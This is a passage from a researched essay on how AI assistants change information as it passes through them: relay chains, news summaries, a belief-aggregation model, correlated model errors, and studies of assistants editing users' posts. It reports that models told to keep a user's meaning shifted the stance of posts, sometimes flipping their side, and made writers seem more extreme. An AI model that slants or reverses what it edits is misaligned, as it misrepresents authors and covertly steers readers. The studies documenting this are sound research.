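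This took a single step, so it may be more relevant to everyday use than the 100 steps before it. Readers take worry in a message as a sign that something is urgent. If Ben writes that the chart frightens him and Ana receives a cheerful update about stock, she may leave it until after her shift. An assistant that polishes a user's own post could have the same effect.

Facts could change too. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent another set of five posts about the same move through the chains, varying the strength of the emotion. In the least emotional post, the writer's last day in the old job is 15 March. In the relayed version that participants read, 15 March is the start date, and the writer needs a home near a light-rail line, though the original doesn't mention housing.

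### What happens in short chains

Few messages go through 100 assistants, and Ben's email went through two. For the early steps, Ghafouri and Ferrara report how quickly each kind of detail disappeared, but not how many of the 26 remained. Half of the hedges and claims were gone after one step, and half of the quotations within three. Names and dates lasted longer. A chain of realistic length may therefore keep most of the basic facts but lose much of what a reader needs to check them.

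But these losses depend on the instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model for "the important parts", which meant leaving things out. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told models to pass on everything. Each message contained 12 facts about a work task, such as who was in charge, the deadline and what not to do. After six steps, a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, had kept at least 97% of the facts in all five formats Zeng tried, from free prose to structured data. It lost nothing when told to write ordinary prose and keep every name and number. Giving the model some analysis to do at each step made almost no difference.

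A much smaller model kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. Companies often use small models for routine steps because they are cheaper, so the weakest model in a chain may determine how much gets through.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also concludes that the instruction to be accurate explains why chains of AI agents had seemed to pass messages on so faithfully. The paper repeated an earlier telephone experiment in which 15 agents had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", and ran it both with and without those words.

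So a chain of assistants doesn't have to lose much. But a complete relay gives Ana as much to read as the original, and she asked for a summary because she was busy. Zeng's messages also contained no quotations, doubts or objections, so the result doesn't show that a better instruction would have preserved Tran's.

How much is lost also depends on the task. Zeng cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses happen when each stage transforms the content instead of copying it. For translation, one such task, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains distorted a text more, and that adding languages or models often made this worse. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) warns that changes too small to notice in one message can also build up over many.

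Even a faithful relay passes on mistakes. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced the name of the person in charge with a wrong one after three steps. The wrong name remained three steps later in 83% to 100% of those chains, about as often as the right name survived in unaltered chains. The model could not have spotted the error, because nothing else in the message revealed it. A colleague who knew the team might have noticed at once. When Ana passes on Ben's news in person, she can also check it against what she knows about the ward.

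### People lose details too

Human messengers set a low standard for accuracy. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had one person describe a picture to another, who repeated the description from memory to the next person, and so on. About 70% of the details were lost after five or six retellings. The AI model took far longer to lose a similar share, though it had each message in front of it and didn't have to rely on memory.

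Ghafouri and Ferrara's summary of the human research describes familiar faults: people simplify stories, grow more certain with repetition and lose track of where a claim came from. But people pass on emotional material especially readily, while the AI chains toned it down. A human chain may therefore be more likely to spread panic, and an AI chain more likely to make a real emergency sound routine.

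*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) offers a fairer comparison with AI summaries because its participants could read the text while they worked. Online workers shortened 16 summaries of medical studies in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64. After the first step, each worker saw only the previous person's version. Other workers shortened the originals directly to the same lengths. At a given length, summaries from the chains conveyed a study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did.

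Both groups wrote to the same lengths, so this gap comes from the retelling, not the word limit. The conclusion, the most important part, deteriorated most. However, a good version partway along a chain could help later workers because somebody had already removed the clutter.

Assistants may have an advantage here. If Ana's assistant can open Ben's original email, it can summarise that email directly, no matter how many people have forwarded and shortened it since. Someone who hears a rumour at lunch usually can't go back to the words of the person who started it.

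### Answers about the news

Broadcasters have tested how well assistants report what journalists have written. The assistants were answering questions rather than relaying messages between people, but both tasks involve a similar step, in which an AI system reads someone else's text and gives the reader a shorter account of it.

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest such test. The union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. Their journalists checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini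 did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

Sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems. This fits the library experiment, where names and quotations disappeared sooner than the main figures. The accompanying toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented sources and an over-confident tone among the faults journalists should look for.

The BBC ran a smaller test earlier in 2025. The later one found some improvement, but the two differ in design and can't be compared directly. The EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). But the assistants it tested are now more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often assistants make errors today.

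Assistants have done better on facts in more recent tests. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Asking a chatbot instead of using a search engine may therefore help people catch this kind of error.

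Context seems to be harder to preserve than facts. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get the facts right but make conspiracy theories look more respectable than they should. Readers could discover such problems by opening the original article, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

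### False alerts under a trusted name

A single AI summary can get a message wrong. In late 2024, an Apple iPhone feature that used AI to shorten notifications sent some BBC readers a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another alert named the darts player Luke Littler as the winner of a world final that hadn't been played yet, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

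Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, describes how Apple's model dropped the word "warrant" from a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, turning it into "Netanyahu arrested". As Willison understood it, the model was small and ran on the phone. Small models also did much worse in Zeng's chains, so a stronger one might have avoided some of these errors.

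The alerts appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps, so readers had reason to trust them. The BBC complained in December. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple replied in January by promising to make the role of AI clearer, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps after more criticism. Getting the mistake fixed took weeks and a complaint from a large organisation with a reputation to defend.

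It also helped that the headlines were public. Thousands of people could compare an alert with the article, and journalists shared the worst examples. Apple kept the summaries for other apps and italicized them to mark them as AI-generated. If one of those summaries garbles a message from Ben to Ana, he sees only what he wrote and she may see only the summary, so neither has a reason to complain.

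## One assistant consulted by everyone: a model of shared beliefs

An assistant can change what people believe without distorting anyone's messages. Suppose it learns from what everyone in a society thinks, forms a summary view and gives that view to everyone who asks. People repeat the view to each other, and the assistant then learns from them again.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. Two of the researchers, Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, also worked on the knowledge-collapse model, in which AI leads people to learn less. The new model leaves out people's effort. The researchers use it to test whether the information people already have is weighted properly once a shared AI system, which they call an aggregator, collects it and gives it back to people.

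### Two rules for updating beliefs

Everyone in the model wants to estimate the same number, such as next month's rainfall. Each person starts with an estimate that equals the truth plus an independent error, and nobody gets any evidence after that. In the first round, people average the estimates of those they listen to, as in DeGroot's rule, while the aggregator takes a first reading of everyone's starting estimates. From then on, two rules apply in every round:

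*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρa*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *β*ᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ(*t*) + *β*ᵢ*a*(*t*)

Here *a*(*t*) is the aggregator's output in round *t*, and *p*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s belief. The training weight *α*ᵢ is how much person *i*'s belief counts in the aggregator's data, and these weights add up to one. People who post a lot online might have large weights. *T*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j* in conversation, and *β*ᵢ is how much person *i* relies on the aggregator instead. *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of its previous output that the aggregator keeps, so the aggregator updates faster when *ρ* is low.

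Everybody's beliefs eventually settle on one value. The starting estimates are all equally reliable, so perfect pooling would give their plain average. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the value people reach. The aggregator helps if it makes this gap smaller than it would be with conversation alone.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive an exact formula for the final value, which is still a weighted average of the starting estimates. The formula gives each person's weight. The aggregator therefore changes only how much each person's starting estimate counts, and adds no facts or mistakes of its own.

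### A majority twice the size of the minority

The researchers apply the formula to a society of two groups, in which the majority is twice the size of the minority. Two people in the same group are five times as likely to have a tie as two people in different groups. This ratio, *h*, measures homophily. Someone in the majority has 5 × 2 = 10 contacts in their own group for every one in the minority, and so gives 10/11 of their attention to their own group. Someone in the minority has five contacts in their own group for every two in the majority, and so gives 2/7 of their attention to the majority.

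If the majority's starting estimates average 1 and the minority's average 0, the final belief equals the weight given to the majority's estimates. Perfect pooling would make it 2/3, or 0.667.

With conversation alone, the majority's influence *m* comes from the attention both groups pay to it, so *m* = (10/11)*m* + (2/7)(1 − *m*). This gives *m* = 22/29, or 0.759. The majority has too much influence because it gives the minority only 9% of its attention, while the minority gives the majority 29%.

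We now add an aggregator with *ρ* = 0.5, and everyone relies on it with *β* = 0.3. We can calculate its share of the total influence, *w*, the same way we did for the newspaper columnist. It keeps half its own influence and gets 0.3 of everybody else's, so *w* = 0.5*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 0.375. The two groups share the other 0.625.

How they share it depends on the training weights. With only two groups, a single number *α* can stand for the majority's total training weight. If *α* = 0.9, the majority's influence is

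*m* = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.375 + 0.7 × (10/11)*m* + 0.7 × (2/7)(0.625 − *m*)

The first term is the attention the majority receives from the aggregator, and the other two are attention from people, who now give conversation only 0.7 of their weight. The solution is *m* = 0.521, which leaves 0.104 for the minority.

These influences apply to beliefs after the first round. By then the aggregator's output is 0.9, the majority's average belief is 10/11 and the minority's is 2/7. The final belief is therefore

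0.375 × 0.9 + 0.521 × 10/11 + 0.104 × 2/7 = 0.841

If *α* = 0.5, the same steps give the majority an influence of 0.388 and the minority 0.237, and the final belief is 0.608.

| | Final belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect pooling | 0.667 | 0 |
| Conversation alone | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| Aggregator with *α* = 0.9 | 0.841 | 0.174 |
| Aggregator with *α* = 0.5 | 0.608 | 0.059 |

So the same technology can nearly double the society's error or cut it by a third, depending on whose views it learns from.

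When both groups rely on the aggregator equally, the final belief is always a blend of *α* and the result of conversation alone. Here the blend is 58.2% *α* and 41.8% conversation, which confirms the earlier results of 0.841 and 0.608. Counting everyone equally (*α* = 0.667) would give 0.705 instead of the ideal 0.667, because the aggregator keeps learning from people whose conversations have already given the majority too much weight. To reach 0.667, the designer would have to set *α* at about 0.60.

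### Why fast updating is risky

A designer who knew exactly who talks to whom, and who relies on the aggregator, could always find training weights that help. In this example, any *α* between about 0.44 and 0.76 would help. But nobody knows this precisely about a real society, and it changes. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that would reduce the learning gap at every level of reliance and across a range of segregation levels.

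Their main theorem shows that whether such weights exist depends on the speed of updating. A range of training weights always helps when *ρ* is above some threshold, but practically none does below it. The proof shows that none helps when *ρ* is 0.5 or less.

Two extreme cases in the example society show why. In the first, the majority relies almost entirely on the aggregator and the minority ignores it. The majority's estimates then reach the minority mostly through the minority's own conversations, and reach the majority mostly through the aggregator. With *ρ* at 0.5, those estimates count for too little unless *α* is above 0.607. In the second, the majority ignores the aggregator and mostly listens to itself. Its views already dominate, so at the same *ρ*, *α* has to be below 0.545, and no value meets both conditions. With slower updating, at *ρ* = 0.9, *α* has to be above 0.583 in the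 first case and below 0.691 in the second, so a value such as 0.65 helps in both.

Slow updating works because the aggregator keeps its first reading of people's beliefs, taken before anyone had talked. As *ρ* approaches 1, the final belief approaches *α*, as if the society had held a single poll and stuck to the result. A fast aggregator keeps taking new readings of beliefs it has already influenced. The researchers compare this to model collapse, in which AI systems get worse after training on AI output.

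The theorem, though, requires a choice of *α* to work even when one group relies on the assistant for everything and its neighbours never use it, which hardly ever happens. If reliance in the example stays between 0.1 and 0.5 for both groups, any *α* from about 0.52 to 0.67 helps even at *ρ* = 0.5. But if the society might be far more divided, with *h* = 40, no *α* is safe even with this moderate variation in reliance. The theorem assumes that segregation might be at least this high when one group is twice the size of the other, although the researchers say they included this condition only to simplify the proof. How worrying the result is therefore depends on how divided the society is, as well as on the AI.

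### Extra weight for the minority

When a majority dominates the data, giving the minority extra weight works only at intermediate levels of segregation. The table shows the same society when the majority gets a training weight of only 0.4 and everyone relies on the aggregator with *β* = 0.1. The ideal is still 0.667.

| Homophily *h* | Conversation alone | With the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.680 | 0.631 |
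| 5 | 0.759 | 0.656 |
| 50 | 0.795 | 0.511 |

When the groups mix freely, conversation already comes close to the ideal, and the extra weight pushes the result past it. At *h* = 5 the majority has too much influence, and the aggregator corrects most of the excess. When the groups hardly talk to each other, the aggregator is almost the only channel between them, so the final belief moves toward the aggregator's own training weight, 0.4.

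Extra weight for the majority has no such middle range. Even in an extremely divided society, conversation alone would never give this majority a weight above 0.8. If *α* is higher than that, the aggregator always makes things worse, and the gap widens as segregation rises.

### Local aggregators

The last part of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Each topic has its own local aggregator, which learns only from the informed group. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. For example, a hospital might have one assistant that learns about medicines from pharmacists and another that learns about patients from nurses.

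The true answer on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. Suppose each group gives a weight of 0.3 to the aggregator for its own topic and 0.1 to the other aggregator, with everything else as in the first example.

| | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.241 | 0.759 |
| One global aggregator, *α* = 0.9 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
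| One global aggregator, *α* = 0.5 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.120 | 0.440 |

A global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics. Any weight it gives the majority narrows the gap on the topic the majority understands and widens the gap on the other by the same amount, so the two gaps always add up to 1. Local aggregators avoid this trade-off, and in the example their gaps add up to 0.56. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always do better than conversation alone on both topics, and always do better than a global aggregator on at least one.

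This advantage comes partly from the model's setup. In the model, people who know nothing about a topic hold a belief of zero as firmly as experts hold the right answer. A local aggregator does well because it leaves those zeros out. A global assistant could leave them out too if it recognised who knew what, and real assistants can often tell a pharmacist's note from a stranger's guess. Local aggregators also need someone to decide in advance which group is informed. That is easy for medicines in general, but harder when the crucial fact is in an unexpected place, such as the purchasing office.

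### Whether different assistants make different mistakes

The model has one aggregator, while real users can choose between several assistants. The available evidence suggests that these assistants' mistakes overlap a good deal, which makes it harder for people who use different ones to catch each other's errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built them. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so we should expect more matches than random picking would produce.

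More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each agreed with the reference verdict 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

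Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation. A user who checks one of these assistants against the other two gets much less reassurance than three matching answers seem to offer. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation between leading models, which hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard weaker models had found each pair.

Weaker models did make different mistakes. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, which suggests that more independent opinions don't help much if many of them are poor.

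Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models that anyone can download. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to detect whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another type of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate of shared errors depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation.

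Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. Comparing the models' answers to those 17 problems would not have revealed the right ones. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a few of the failures could be due to faulty answer keys. Newer models may also solve some of these problems.

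Error correction also depends on the total number of mistakes. Three assistants that are each right 92% of the time and share many of their errors may still serve people better than three poorly informed friends whose errors are unrelated. The remaining errors are dangerous because agreement between assistants makes wrong answers look settled.

### A river of similar answers

For questions with no right answer, the worry is that everyone gets the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

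*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found this evidence weaker than it looked. The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse. A later version of the original paper says that its comparison is not a matched baseline.

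But some of the effect remained. Pairs of answers in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and 80.5% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models mentioned a river. Neither team compared the models with people, who may also often compare time to a river. Wenger and Kenett, whose 2025 research Kim and colleagues cite, did compare models with people and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

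Similar suggestions could matter more in science, where a neglected idea may be the right one. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested 12 models from four providers by having them read papers and propose new hypotheses. Proposals from different providers were nearly as similar as repeated proposals from one model. A research group that asked several assistants might think it had surveyed the options when it had seen only part of them. The test used the same kind of similarity score as Jiang and colleagues, so some of the resemblance may reflect that the models were all discussing the same paper.

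Shared errors do harm only if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The errors of three older models on its questions had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure is inflated because the models' errors are all measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any information. Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no detectable pull of human forecasts toward the models' views after accounting for everyone moving closer to the truth. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered only the first months after the release. Skilled forecasters are also probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

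### New evidence, reasons and checks

Slow updating looks safe in the model because the correct answer never changes. But when a hospital changes its supplier, the old dose becomes wrong overnight. If everyone the aggregator learns from switched to the new dose at once, then with *ρ* = 0.9 its output after ten rounds would still be 35% of the way from the new dose to the old one. With *ρ* = 0.5, almost none of the old answer would remain. A slow aggregator protects people from having their own beliefs fed back to them, but it also preserves mistakes that others have already corrected. The theorem covers only the first effect, so it is a poor basis for telling companies to update their assistants less often.

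Simple averaging is another large simplification, because DeGroot's rule ignores people's reasons. An assistant can read a pharmacist's explanation and see that it settles the matter, even if many nurses disagree. Companies also don't train assistants by averaging their users' current opinions. The training weights roughly represent many decisions about which texts to include and which answers to reward. Nobody has measured *α*, *β* or *ρ* for a real assistant, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments on training weights as future work.

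The model's most important assumption for error correction is that nobody can check anything. If everyone gave just 1% of their attention to a source that was always right, such as the label on the bottle, the same averaging rule would eventually move all beliefs to the truth, whatever the training weights. The aggregator would affect only how long this took. The delay could still be very important, since patients might get the wrong dose in the meantime.

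*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) presents a rival model that includes checking and lets the AI add its own errors. In each round, people pick up errors from each other and from the AI, and checking removes a fixed share of them. The AI then retrains partly on what people believe. Social media can magnify errors as people pass them on, for example by promoting surprising claims. If people get half their information from AI and sharing magnifies errors by 20%, the equations imply that checking must remove more than about 9% of the error in each round to stop small errors from growing. If sharing doesn't magnify errors, any amount of checking makes them die out.

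These equations are approximations that hold only when beliefs are close to the truth, so they can show when errors start to grow but not how large they become. They also assume that every check is equally effective. In practice, a nurse who reads the label can catch a mistake that every assistant makes, while a nurse who asks a second assistant may get the same wrong answer.

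## AI that rewrites and annotates people's posts

An assistant that edits people's posts may add a slant, unlike the shared aggregator in Acemoglu and Lin's model, which adds no opinion of its own. If millions of people use the same assistant, it could push them all in the same direction.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a slant and modelled how it would spread. They discuss three real features. LinkedIn had a button that improved members' posts, YouTube summarises videos, and X has an "Explain this post" button that adds context from Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They imitated LinkedIn's feature with other models and tested X's more directly, but did not test YouTube's.

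### Asking for a better post

The researchers took old Twitter posts for and against abortion, atheism, action on climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They asked nine language models to improve each post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. In a second test, the models turned one-sentence arguments about subjects such as gun control and the death penalty into posts. Together, the two tests covered 13 topics. Eight of the models were free to download, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers told all nine to keep the user's voice and meaning.

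Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), based on which side's human-written texts it resembled more. The software classified 87% of the original posts and 90% of the arguments correctly.

Google's Gemma 3 12B pushed posts toward "in favour" on every Twitter topic except atheism, where it pushed them toward "against". The other models mostly pushed posts in the same directions. These results cover only posts that stayed on the author's side, because few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view. But the models also produced many posts that the software placed on the opposite side, and the table shows how often two of the models did so.

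| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | Luna: against to for | Luna: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Luna changed sides less often than Gemma, and on atheism it leaned slightly the other way. On the other four topics its changes were still heavily one-sided.

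An author would surely catch some of these changes. One person addressed a post to the UN in mock alarm about ice cracking in summer, with the hashtag #climatechangehoax. A Ministral model's version cited "new research" and ended with #ClimateAction. Smaller changes are easier to miss. A feminist wrote, sarcastically, that wanting a better world apparently made them ugly. A Llama model turned this into a proud statement that speaking up for equality made the writer "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

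Part of the slant may come from this upbeat tone rather than from politics. Posts against atheism are often religious, and several of the models' versions dwell on hope or gratitude, which could explain why atheism was the exception. The software had also learned from human writing, so it might mistake cheerful prose for support. As a check, the researchers told Gemma to take viewpoints ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the scores moved in the expected directions. So the software detects real changes of stance, but it may overestimate their size.

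A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits posts. The correlation between opinions and edits was only moderate (0.41), and models whose answers favored atheism tended to edit posts to be less favorable to it.

### Writers mostly accept the changes

People may not correct a slant before posting. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another version of each paragraph from the person's draft, notes or rating of how far they agreed. Participants were asked to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

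Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The least confident writers seemed about 18 points more confident, which made it harder for readers to tell who was unsure. In a later experiment, the AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human versions did.

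Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning a new group about it did not lead them to edit more. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't help either. The added extremity fell by 55% when the AI wrote several drafts and software chose the one it predicted would distort the stance least. But writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, down from 59%, so companies have little commercial reason to do this.

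Participants had little at stake, and people posting under their own names may check more carefully or refuse help. According to Entrepreneur, LinkedIn's chief executive said its writing tool was less popular than he had expected because members could face a backlash for posting AI text. In July 2026 the company replaced its post-improvement tool with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice. But *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also cites a study by the detection company Pangram that flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated. Members who avoid LinkedIn's tool may use another assistant instead.

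Writing with an assistant can also change the writer's mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people whether social media is good for society and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey moved the same way. The assistant's choice of topics may be part of the reason. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a positive assistant often suggested global connections, while a critical one often suggested addiction and bullying.

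Two later experiments, with 2,582 people in total, found similar shifts. In the first, opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than when people read the same arguments as a list. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. The second experiment tested warnings, which made no difference.

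The researchers deliberately biased all these assistants and measured people's opinions soon afterwards, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant changes opinions, or for how long. Designers could also use suggestions to connect people who disagree, which *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) examines.

### Stubborn people with an editor between them

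Tsirtsis and colleagues' model leaves out this effect on writers and follows what happens to readers. It extends a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. As in DeGroot's rule, people average the views they hear, but they also stay partly attached to the view they started with:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention person *i* gives to person *j*. Person *i*'s stubbornness, *λ*ᵢ, is the weight they keep on their starting opinion. *y*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s opinion as others perceive it. Without AI, *y*ⱼ(*t*) equals *x*ⱼ(*t*), and people can keep disagreeing forever because they started with different opinions.

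Tsirtsis and colleagues put an AI system between the two, so that *y*ⱼ = *f*(*x*ⱼ). If an assistant edits somebody's post, *x* is what the author thinks and *y* is what the edited post expresses. If it explains the post to a reader, *x* is the opinion in the post and *y* is the opinion that the explanation supports. In the simplest version,

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

The AI pulls every post toward an opinion *ν*, called the neutral point, and the original opinion keeps a weight *m* between 0 and 1. The AI has the same effect as an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and always holds opinion *ν*.

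Suppose everyone in a town starts at 0.5 on whether to close the high street to cars. Let *λ* be 0.2, *m* be 0.9 and *ν* be 1. The AI turns a post at 0.5 into one at 0.55, a change its author may not notice. After reading such posts, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54. They post again, the AI turns 0.54 into 0.586, and opinions move to about 0.569. Opinions eventually settle at 0.643, a shift of 0.143, although the AI never changed a post by more than 0.05.

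### When a small shift grows

If everyone is equally stubborn, and receives as much attention as they give, the final shift in the average is

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)) × (1 − *m*)(*ν* − average starting opinion)

The part after the multiplication sign is the AI's one-off effect on people's starting opinions, here 0.05. The fraction before it is the multiplier, here 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9.

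The network amplifies the one-off effect whenever *m*(1 − *λ*) is greater than *λ*. With *m* at 0.9, that happens only if stubbornness (*λ*) is below about 0.47. If people give at least half the weight to their starting views, the network never amplifies the effect. At *λ* = 0.6, for example, the townspeople's average would move by only 0.031.

The average can never move past *ν*, and the multiplier can never exceed (1 − *λ*)/*λ*, which is 4 in the example. If the average starts at *ν*, it doesn't move at all, though individuals still can. If half the town starts at 0.9, the other half at 0.1, and *ν* is 0.5, the AI makes each side sound closer to the other than it is.

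The effect weakens when some people refuse the AI's edits, but much of it remains. If 60% of the posts that each person reads go through the AI, the townspeople settle at 0.597, about two-thirds of the full shift. If half the town used an assistant with *ν* = 1 and the other half used a rival with *ν* = 0, the two would cancel out and the average would stay at 0.5. But the nine models mostly leaned the same way, and the three that Röttger and colleagues tested also changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure. Choosing between today's assistants may therefore offer little protection.

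The simple formula also doesn't fit Röttger and colleagues' results well. In the formula, AI always pulls people's expressed opinions closer together, but they found that AI made writers seem more extreme. An AI that exaggerated both sides equally might leave the average opinion unchanged and make the disagreement look larger.

### Real networks with invented opinions

To make their simulations more realistic, Tsirtsis and colleagues used records of who was connected to whom on Twitter (about 81,000 users), Facebook and Google Plus. They replaced the simple formula with curves estimated from Gemma's actual edits and had the AI edit every post by 60% of the users. On abortion, the average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's slant by up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. The total shift could still be small if the one-off effect was tiny.

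Only the connections in the simulation came from real people. The researchers chose the simulated users' starting opinions and stubbornness, and these users never unfollow anyone, check a claim or discount a post that sounds like AI. Gemma also changed people's stance more than Luna did on most topics.

How firmly people hold their views matters most, and nobody has measured this for these features. The feed experiments during the 2020 US election hardly changed people's political attitudes, which suggests that people hold political views firmly and that there would be little amplification. People may be easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions, such as whether a new drug is safe.

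The model doesn't specify which opinion is correct, so it can't show whether a shift in opinion leaves people better or worse informed. An AI that makes climate sceptics' posts sound less sceptical may bring readers closer to the truth. But people also use posts to judge how many others disagree and why, and edited posts can mislead them about that even if nobody's opinion changes. If editing makes a dissenter seem to agree, the post is also unlikely to start an argument that exposes a mistake.

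### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

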